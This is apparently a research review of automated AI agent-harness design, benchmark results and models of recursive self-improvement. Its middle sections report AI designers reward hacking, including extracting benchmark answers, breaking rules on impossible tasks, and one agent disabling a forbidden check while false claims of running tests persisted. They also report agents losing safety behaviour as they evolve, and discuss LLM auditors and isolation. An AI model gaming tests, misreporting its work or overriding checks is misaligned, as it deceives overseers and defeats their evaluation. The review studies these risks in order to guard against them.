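GPT-5.6 Sol finished only 1.2 points below the human-built harness. About four fifths of its gain came from search, where the starting harness had no dedicated web tools. On general tasks, it beat the human-built harness by two tasks out of 64, and on office work it closed a little over half of a 5.5-point gap.

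The choice of tasks probably makes the gains look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues kept only tasks on which better harnesses scored higher. They selected these tasks using 12 harnesses evolved by four models, and three of those models then took the top three places in the ranking. These three may simply be the strongest designers, but the selection could also favour tasks that suit the kinds of harness they write.

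The designers often found a good structure early and then made it worse. In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues similarly found that the best version for tool-use tasks usually appeared in the first half of a run. More time therefore helps only if the designer can tell when to stop, or if a program automatically keeps the best version.

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each started from a 49-line harness and ended with one that performed on par with Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness also did so on benchmarks that were not used in the search. But the confidence intervals for several of these comparisons include zero, so "on par" partly means that the tests were too small to detect a difference.

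At least one evolved harness has scored higher than a leading commercial one on a benchmark. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their harness scored 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 71.9% for Codex, a difference of four or five tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues later found that AHE, the method that produced this harness, generalised poorly in short searches.

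A few months of progress in models probably explains some of the difference between the Meta-Agent Challenge and Evo-Bench. But the designers in Evo-Bench also had full logs of their agents' work and special tools for analysing them and tracking experiments, whereas those in the Meta-Agent Challenge mainly learned which tasks had failed. Such support can matter a good deal. In VeRO, the same model gained 3 points with plain Claude Code and 11 with the full set of tools.

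### Cheating under pressure to score

A designer with a score to maximise can also raise it by reward hacking, which means exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Lu and colleagues expected this, so they had an auditing agent, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and logs of every run. It flagged five of the 117 runs, including at least three by GPT-5.3-Codex and at least one by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

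In one case during the benchmark's development, GPT-5.3-Codex found a way to extract the answers to all 591 development questions in science. Those answers didn't help on the hidden test, which had different questions. None of the five flagged runs inflated its test score, and some did very badly. GPT-5.3-Codex's flagged attempt at software bugs scored 6.0%, while its two clean attempts scored about 41%. Lu and colleagues kept the flagged runs in the averages, so the model's 29.3% average in that domain understates how well it designs agents when it follows the rules.

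To check the auditor, the researchers needed examples of cheating. Models nearly always refused when asked directly to attack the benchmark. The researchers then made the designers' task impossible by withholding the access that the finished agent needed to call its model. Seven of eight designers broke the rules without being asked to. The refusals were therefore a poor predictor of what the models would do when cheating was the easiest way to get a score.

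Lu and colleagues conclude that strong pressure to optimise causes cheating. The eight trials show that an impossible task can trigger it. The evidence is weaker for ordinary runs because the researchers didn't compare designers under high and low pressure.

In a similar case, some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set up a check for these false claims and had the system evolve agents to pass it. One agent got a perfect score by disabling part of the check, which its instructions had told it not to do, and the false claims continued. The hidden answers were safe, but the agent could edit code that the scoring relied on. A test therefore has to protect everything that feeds into the score as well as the answers.

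### When a better score makes an agent less safe

An agent can also become less safe while getting better at its tasks, because most searches reward only task performance. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of agents' safety training weakened as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and that agents introduced security flaws when they created tools or reused existing ones. After AFlow optimised an agent's workflow for programming, the agent also refused fewer requests for harmful code. These problems affected even agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

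This can happen without anyone intending it. If every task in the search is legitimate, a refusal always counts as a failure, so an instruction to keep going until the job is done will raise the score. The search has no test that would reveal how that instruction affects the agent's response to harmful requests.

The obvious remedy is to add safety tests to the rule for accepting edits. In Self-Harness, for example, Hangfan Zhang and colleagues already reject edits that lower the number of tasks passed, and could do the same for safety tests. But rare failures are hard to catch this way. If an edit makes an agent do something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no problem in 100 independent test runs is

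$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Reducing this to 5% would take about 300 runs, and a search that considers dozens of edits would need to repeat those runs for each edit.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that every edit come with a "change contract" that states which part of the harness changes, which failure the edit should fix, what must stay the same, which test could prove the edit wrong and how to undo it. The paper also recommends trying new versions on a small share of real work first. These practices are sensible, but someone still needs to check that a contract written by the designer is accurate and complete.

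### Auditing designs that people can read

Hu and colleagues argue that writing agents as code makes them safer because people can read and debug the designs. Reading code is easier than interpreting the weights of a neural network. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version of its code, so people could find the edit that disabled the check. VeRO also saves each change separately, which let Ursekar and colleagues trace the drop on SimpleQA to a single new tool.

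People can read the code in principle, but they may not have time to. The agents in Hu and colleagues' paper were short functions, and even there, a name such as "Verified Multimodal Agent" misdescribed the code. The coding harnesses in *HarnessDev* added a median of 17,111 lines to the starting harness. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing that many lines would take a person more than 40 hours, and a search may produce dozens of harnesses.

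The code also determines only part of what an agent does, because the model inside it makes many of the decisions. A reviewer who approves a harness with one model can't assume it will behave the same way with another. A designer can also cheat during development without leaving a trace in the agent it submits, so an auditor has to read the logs as well.

Researchers have therefore begun to use models as auditors. In the test by Lu and colleagues, the auditor's verdicts matched a human's in all eight trials, seven of which contained violations. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. An auditor that caught only 65% of violations would still catch all seven about 5% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because only one run was clean. The auditor was also one of the models that took part as designers, so it might miss tricks that it would not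 recognise as cheating in its own work.

Isolation doesn't require anyone to understand the code. Lu and colleagues kept the answers in a separate container, blocked access to the test questions until development had ended, and routed all model calls through a program that enforced the limits. Ursekar and colleagues also blocked access to the test set and prevented designers from editing the evaluation code. These measures worked for the hidden tests in the Meta-Agent Challenge, but the development answers still leaked in a way the researchers hadn't anticipated. Isolation also can't remove what a model already knows. Most of these benchmarks use public questions, which may have appeared in training data, and Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for leaked answers.

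## How much can a better architecture add to a fixed model?

Most of the searches described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. A harness around a frozen model can draw out what the model knows, check its answers and combine several attempts, but it can't teach the model anything. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the harness can recognise a correct answer every time. With n independent attempts, the chance of success is

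$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in one attempt, 20 independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 64%. If it has a 0.1% chance, 20 attempts raise it to only 2%, and reaching 50% would take about 700. Without a reliable way to check answers, the harness does worse because it may pick a wrong one.

A harness can also add ability from outside the model. A harness that passes chess positions to a chess program will play well with almost any model, but the skill comes from the chess program. If the model also has to write its own harness, its ability also limits the search for a better one. Weng (2026) recounts in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that STOP, an early self-improving program, improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

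### One model, two scores

A poor harness can also keep a model well below its limit. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC grid puzzles. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

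| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

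The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer built for the model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. More computation can't explain the gap, because the adapter runs cost less at every setting. They also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting.

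Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above Astra's best score in the Standard harness. There should be little hidden reasoning to retain at that setting, so much of the gap probably comes from how each harness handles the history. But ARC Prize tested the two features together, so we can't tell from its scores how much each contributes.

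OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits when its models score higher, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show a similar effect.

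Neither feature contains any advice about the games. Astra could evidently learn to play them, and the Standard harness stopped it from using much of what it had learned. ARC Prize now reports both scores, but it still defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models and thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed in it.

The model matters at least as much as the harness here. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW warns that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a new model and a new harness.

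Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in the official harness. The 99.95% is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

### Simple and elaborate coding harnesses

On coding tasks, the choice of harness usually matters much less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They also repeated many of the runs unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance. The table shows how many tasks four of the models solved out of the 45 hardest usable ones in SWE-bench Verified, with repeated runs separated by commas.

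| Model | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, the same share as running one harness twice. Switching the model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted the rest of the benchmark, about 445 tasks. On those tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses. However, Opus 5.5 solved at least 93% of them in every harness, so no harness could have added much to its score.

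The larger differences depended on the model. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that reaches the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher on the hard tasks in OpenCode than in Mini-SWE-Agent, so an engineer who tested only one of these models would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

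Much of a large harness also seems unnecessary. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a version from a year earlier. Each time, the number of tasks Opus 5 solved differed from its usual number by at most one. They also cite a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

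Other comparisons mostly agree. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests. No model had a higher pass rate in the Codex, OpenHands or Pi harness than in Mini-SWE-Agent, and in five of the twelve comparisons the pass rate was clearly lower. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models on 642 tasks and found that the harness mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in Mini-SWE-Agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) measured a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, but pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points.

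There are exceptions. In *ANCHOR* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, another coding agent. Two other models scored higher in Cline than in OpenCode, by 10.5 and 14.1 points. The paper didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant. Some large gaps also reflect how well researchers connected a harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

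These results fit those on ARC-AGI-3. Mini-SWE-Agent is small, but it retains the full history and gives the model a command line, which can do most of what specialised tools do. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 removed information that Astra needed. Improving a harness therefore seems to help most when it lacks something basic, and further additions help much less. Weaker models may need more support, which would fit the large gains Self-Harness reported from a minimal starting point.

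### Harnesses and time horizons

METR, a research organisation, tracks AI progress by models' time horizons, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR usually runs models in its own general harnesses, so critics have suspected that it underestimates what the models can do in specialised products.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. It also compared Codex with Triframe, in which one model call gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

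Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the agent it was compared with. METR resampled its data many times to estimate the uncertainty. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence slightly favours Triframe. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit barely changed its result.

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. The author initially overlooked METR's tests, and conceded in the post's comments that the result was surprising. The post's claim and METR's result could both be correct, because METR's agents work alone, while these products mainly serve people who check and redirect the work. In METR's runs, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering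 further help, although there was no user. METR also thinks its versions of the two products could perform moderately better with some changes.

### Techniques that move into training

A few years ago, the gains available without retraining looked much larger. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use, prompting and choosing among several answers. It estimated how much extra training computation would produce the same improvement as each technique. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The review included some fine-tuning that used little computation, so not all of these gains came from frozen models.

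Developers have since trained models to do some of this themselves. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had to put worked examples in the prompt to get step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they reply or use a tool, and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long. Developers can also train new models on records of agents at work, which *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

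If this continues, each new model will make some existing designs obsolete. When Meta Agent Search was repeated with GPT-5, the best agent it discovered did no better than plain reasoning, which fits this prediction. Obsolescence also shortens the time a search has to repay its cost. If a design must answer 15,000 questions to break even, and a model that doesn't need the design arrives after 10,000, the search loses money.

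But training can also make a model depend on its harness. Astra does far better when the harness retains its reasoning, as OpenAI's harnesses do during training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. A search may therefore reject a good new architecture because the model was not trained with it.

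*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) raises the question of which parts of a harness are essential and which only suit models at one level of ability. Weng argues that models may absorb many improvements, but that the connection to outside information and tools will remain. She compares this with prompt engineering, where clever wording became less important as models improved, but people still had to specify "goals, constraints, context, and evaluation". Even a very capable model has to be given details such as which bug a company wants fixed and which files it isn't allowed to delete, because its weights don't contain them.

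This is a good argument that agents will continue to need harnesses, but it doesn't show that searches will keep finding large gains in them. A search can discover some missing context, such as the fact that an app splits lists across pages, but it can't discover what users want, because it needs a score that already reflects their goals. Weng also wants the evaluation and permission controls to stay outside the part that a search can change. She expects harnesses to contain fewer hand-written rules and more general mechanisms as models improve, and thinks models should eventually manage their own context.

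### Changing the weights as well

A search can also get past the limit of a frozen model by training the model along the way. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full log of each test, then decides whether to rewrite the harness or train the model inside it, gpt-oss-120b. The training uses reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of added weights. In all three tasks, the system started by rewriting the harness and switched to training when progress stalled.

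| Task | First harness | Best after harness edits | Best after training too | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Writing fast code for a graphics chip (runtime in microseconds) | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Removing noise from gene activity data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

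Hebbar and colleagues observe that harness edits, in their own work and in earlier research, are mostly "software-engineering hygiene", such as parsing outputs, retrying failed steps and passing tool calls to the right code. The edits for the graphics chip task fit this description. They fed compiler errors back to the model and measured runtimes, but made the code only 1.14 times as fast. The edits for the legal task fit less well, because they made the harness rely on a conventional text classifier, a substantial change of method that added ability from outside the language model.

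The further gains from training are less certain than they appear in the table. On the legal task, the system scored its training attempts on the test cases, so the 70.1% doesn't measure performance on unseen cases. On the gene data, the first trained version added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values. A harness edit could have added the same two lines, though Hebbar and colleagues treat them as knowledge that only training could supply. Training also gave the system many more attempts, and Hebbar and colleagues report no harness search with an equal budget. Weng calls the evidence provisional, partly because the model making the changes is much stronger than the one doing the tasks.

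HarnessX, another system that can change both the harness and the model, got most of its gain from the harness. According to *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses*, harness changes alone brought an average gain of 14.5% across three benchmarks, and training the model as well added 4.7%. Those benchmarks cover simulated household tasks, web research and software bugs, where an agent's success depends heavily on its tools and procedures. Writing fast graphics code, by contrast, requires detailed knowledge of the chip, and a frozen model without it will rarely produce a good attempt for the harness to select.

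## Why might automated agent design speed up AI progress?

Hu and colleagues argue that automated agent design "may prove to be the fastest path to developing powerful agents". They reason that many useful building blocks are still undiscovered, and that people would need a long time to find them all and work out how they combine.

A stronger claim is that automated design could speed itself up, because the meta agent is also an agent. A search could improve the meta agent, the improved meta agent could run a better search, and progress might keep getting faster. The statistician I. J. Good made the general argument in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that the explosion may not follow, because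 each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the loop might run short of something that better designs can't supply.

### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true.

1. AI systems can find better agents than people would have built with the same time and money.
2. Those agents are also better at designing agents.
3. The gains last long enough for later rounds to build on them.
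4. Nothing else limits the pace.

The first premise holds in some cases. Automated searches have greatly improved minimal harnesses and added a few points to good ones, and the best designer in Evo-Bench came within 1.2 points of a human-built harness. These results are closer to matching engineers than to clearly beating them. Matching them could still save time, because a search can finish in hours.

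The second premise needs separate evidence, because solving tasks and designing agents are different skills. For example, Meta-Harness found a legal harness that lists every possible criminal charge with an example, which doesn't help anyone write another harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some support, since its edited agents broke their own code less often than the original did. *Harness^2* (2026) uses a method based on this premise. After refining a harness for one task, the system adds the reusable parts and lessons to the improver's own harness, so the designer changes from one task to the next. The model's weights stay fixed, and the system never sees the correct answers.

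The third premise is doubtful for harnesses alone. Developers train new models to do what older ones needed a harness for, and a new model can also change which harness works best. A loop that improves harnesses for one model may therefore have to start again when the next model is released. The fourth premise concerns the rest of AI development, where most of the disagreement lies.

### What "faster" could mean

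Suppose a team needs 12 months to make its agents twice as good by some measure. An automated search that does the next year's design work in one month puts the team 11 months ahead. If later doublings still take 12 months, the search has saved labour once without changing the pace of progress. If every later doubling takes six months, progress is faster but steady. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then six, then three), the pace keeps rising. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 24 months. A real system would hit some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then.

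Cunningham and colleagues call the third case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meaning varies so much. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of them, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, while others reserve it for full autonomy or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Under the first definition, a company can truthfully say that recursive self-improvement has begun when it has only made a one-off saving.

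Rising scores can't show which case applies. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" as positive if a system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that improves more with the same resources. Progress can accelerate in calendar time without recursive gain, for example because more people work in parallel and share their results. A lab whose agents improve faster after it triples its computing budget may have no recursive gain.

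### A loop with a fixed strength

Suppose an improvement makes the designer better, and the better designer finds a further improvement that is a fraction f of the first. That improvement leads to another, which is f times as large again. If the first gain is g, the total is

$$g + fg + f^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-f}$$

as long as f is below 1. With a first gain of 10 points and f = 0.5, the total is 20 points. With f = 0.9, it is 100 points. If f is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

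So a feedback loop may only make a one-off gain larger. If people keep adding new gains of 10 points a year, a loop with f = 0.5 eventually doubles the pace to 20 points a year. Total gains grow without limit, with no further human contributions, only if f is 1 or more.

The formula also assumes f never changes. Suppose it starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.3 each round as the easy improvements run out. The first gain of 10 points leads to gains of 12, 10.8, 6.5 and 1.9 points, and then to nothing, for a total of about 41 points. Someone who measured only the first round would find f above 1 and might predict an explosion.

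If the model inside the harness is frozen, f has to fall eventually, because each better harness leaves less of the model's ability unused. A lasting acceleration would therefore also require better models.

### From the harness to the weights

Better agents can lead to better models in two ways. First, agents can do research on models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first wrote code and documents as at any other technology company. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and more recently agents have been able to write and edit entire files on their own. A harness that helps an agent run experiments could therefore help produce the next model, even if the harness soon becomes obsolete.

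Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovered algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself relies on language models, so these improvements can help build better versions of it. The effect is weak, though, because a 1% cut in training time doesn't produce a much better AlphaEvolve.

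Second, agents can produce training data. Developers can train a model on only the good traces, or logs, of an agent's work. If a harness raises the success rate on a difficult task from 1% to 10%, the same number of runs yields ten times as many successful examples. Training on these examples might build the harness's gain into the model's weights, so that the model could later succeed without the harness.

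*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee et al., July 2026) proposes designing harnesses for this second use. Its harness is a written description of the agents' roles, the order they work in and the information they pass to each other. In each round, an agent completes a task, and a judging model compares the result with the previous round's. Another model then reads the history of these verdicts and rewrites the harness. Each round needs only one new attempt and one comparison, whereas most searches have to test many candidates.

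One test of automated agent design used 30 invented machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After two rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, also with two rewrites, beat a built-in mode that can start several agents, at 60% lower cost.

The limits of these results matter more to the acceleration argument than the gains do. Sonnet's improvement levelled off after two to four rounds, and it didn't consistently catch up with the stronger Opus 4.7. The first rewrite also changed the harness much more than later ones did. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means the same, the original and the first rewrite scored 0.82, while later consecutive versions scored 0.97 to 0.99. So the harness half of the loop soon yielded little further improvement. Lee and colleagues say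 they studied only this half. They didn't train a new model on the traces, and the scores came from models acting as judges, so the experiment can't show whether the preferred outputs would make better training data.

*HELIX* (2026) tested 65 candidate harnesses. The best single one covered 4.0% more tasks than Pi, an existing harness, but all the candidates together covered up to 58.0% more. In ordinary use, only the 4.0% gain is relevant, because someone has to choose a harness before seeing the result. Training can benefit from the larger gain, because a program can check all the attempts and keep the successes. Failed attempts are useful too, because the model can learn from the difference between a success and a failure on the same task. However, 65 attempts with a single harness would also solve more tasks than one attempt, so part of the 58.0% gain may come from repetition rather than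 the variety of designs.

Other researchers alternate between changing the harness and training the model. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes two such methods. Co-Harness tests changes to the harness and then trains the model on traces from the improved version, while WHALE alternates between training on selected successful attempts and searching for new harnesses. But a new harness may require behaviour that the model hasn't learned, and a newly trained model may work better with a different harness, so each round may lose some of the previous round's gains.

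### A model of accelerating research

Once agents help to improve models, the question becomes one that economists have studied for other technologies, which is whether past discoveries make new ones come faster. A simple model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c \cdot A^{\varphi} \cdot (A \cdot L)^{\lambda}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **A** is the quality of AI algorithms. If A doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much.
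- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A improves.
- **L** is the amount of hardware that runs AI researchers, which stays fixed. A · L is then the amount of research labour they supply.
- **φ** (phi) measures how past progress affects the difficulty of finding more. The lower it is, the faster ideas become hard to find.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
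- **c** is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c \cdot L^{\lambda} \cdot A^{\varphi+\lambda-1}$$

The growth rate rises as A rises only if φ + λ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi} > 1$$

With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the ratio is 1.33. Each doubling of A then takes about 13% less time than the previous one, so the eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first. With φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.6, the ratio is 0.75, and the eleventh doubling takes four times as long as the first. Fairly small changes in φ and λ, which are hard to measure, therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows down. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Erdil and colleagues, who found it possible that φ + λ exceeds 1 but had only imperfect and mixed evidence.

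Much of the case for taking the explosive outcome seriously comes from Forethought, a research organisation. In 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that fully automating AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress in software alone would feed on itself. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this with four quantities: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of what software can achieve, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. The returns to software research determine whether progress accelerates, but the other quantities matter just as much for its effects, because slow acceleration might take decades to matter and acceleration that starts close to the limits would soon end.

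*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways that better technology can speed up AI research, and agent design could contribute to both. Efficiency gains increase the amount of research that a given amount of computing power supplies. For example, a harness that halves the tokens needed for each experiment doubles the number of experiments that can be run on the same budget. Capability gains reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do, as when a harness lets an agent diagnose a failed training run for the first time. If the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck, efficiency gains on the automated tasks add little.

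### Work that stays slow

The growth model leaves out most bottlenecks. Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, and AI makes 30% of the work ten times faster. That work now takes three days instead of 30, and the cycle takes 73 days. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

which here is 1/0.73, or about 1.37. Making the same work ten times faster again would raise this only to 1.42, and even if the work took no time at all, the figure would be 1.43. Each further improvement of the same kind is worth less, so f falls. Automating more kinds of work helps much more than speeding up work that is already fast. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole cycle would be about 5.3 times faster.

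Evaluation will probably be one of the slow parts. Testing a change on work that takes an agent two weeks can take much longer than writing the change. Testing designers takes even more attempts. In Meta Agent Search, scoring an agent took 128 questions on most benchmarks, so testing the 30 agents that a designer produced took 3,840 attempts. Comparing 30 designers this way would take 115,200 attempts, with only one noisy search for each designer. Lee and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that harness evolution doesn't consistently beat simple sampling or revision when given the same budget.

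Training compute could also limit progress, since some algorithms pay off only in large models. An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues illustrates this with an extreme case:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where C is capability and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but any further improvement in A adds nothing until T grows. They present evidence by Gundlach and colleagues that past algorithmic progress did favour large models. But they also point out that researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected to have more compute, and might have found others if they had not.

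Research also requires computing power for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu asked whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it. Researchers can get by with less compute by planning experiments better or testing ideas on small models. If they can do this easily enough, progress can accelerate with a fixed amount of compute whenever φ + λ is above 1. If they can't, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can do only a limited amount of effective research, because they have to wait for experiments. Acceleration would then require φ itself to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then already have been able to produce explosive progress.

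One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how readily labs replace one with the other when their relative prices change. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The study used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay and labs used more of it per researcher. Using raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.

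But the largest models also grew, so experiments on nearly full-sized models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments labs could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

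The first estimate makes a software explosion plausible and the second nearly rules it out. The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. But an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could badly distort the second estimate.

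Adding more AI researchers also helps only up to a point, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, whose title states that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI can do all of the research.

### The easy improvements go first

Diminishing returns could slow the loop even with plenty of compute. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but a person may still have to pick the rest. An agent's early gains are therefore a poor guide to how much more it will improve the algorithm.

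METR has studied a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for that money. The models made only small contributions. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The test also covers only one problem, for which people had already found many of the easier improvements.

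Cunningham and colleagues show how AI's uneven ability to improve different steps of a process can produce a "growth spurt". Suppose a process has two steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Further improvements to that step can never raise the factor above 2. Progress accelerates while the second step still uses much of the compute and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the first step too.

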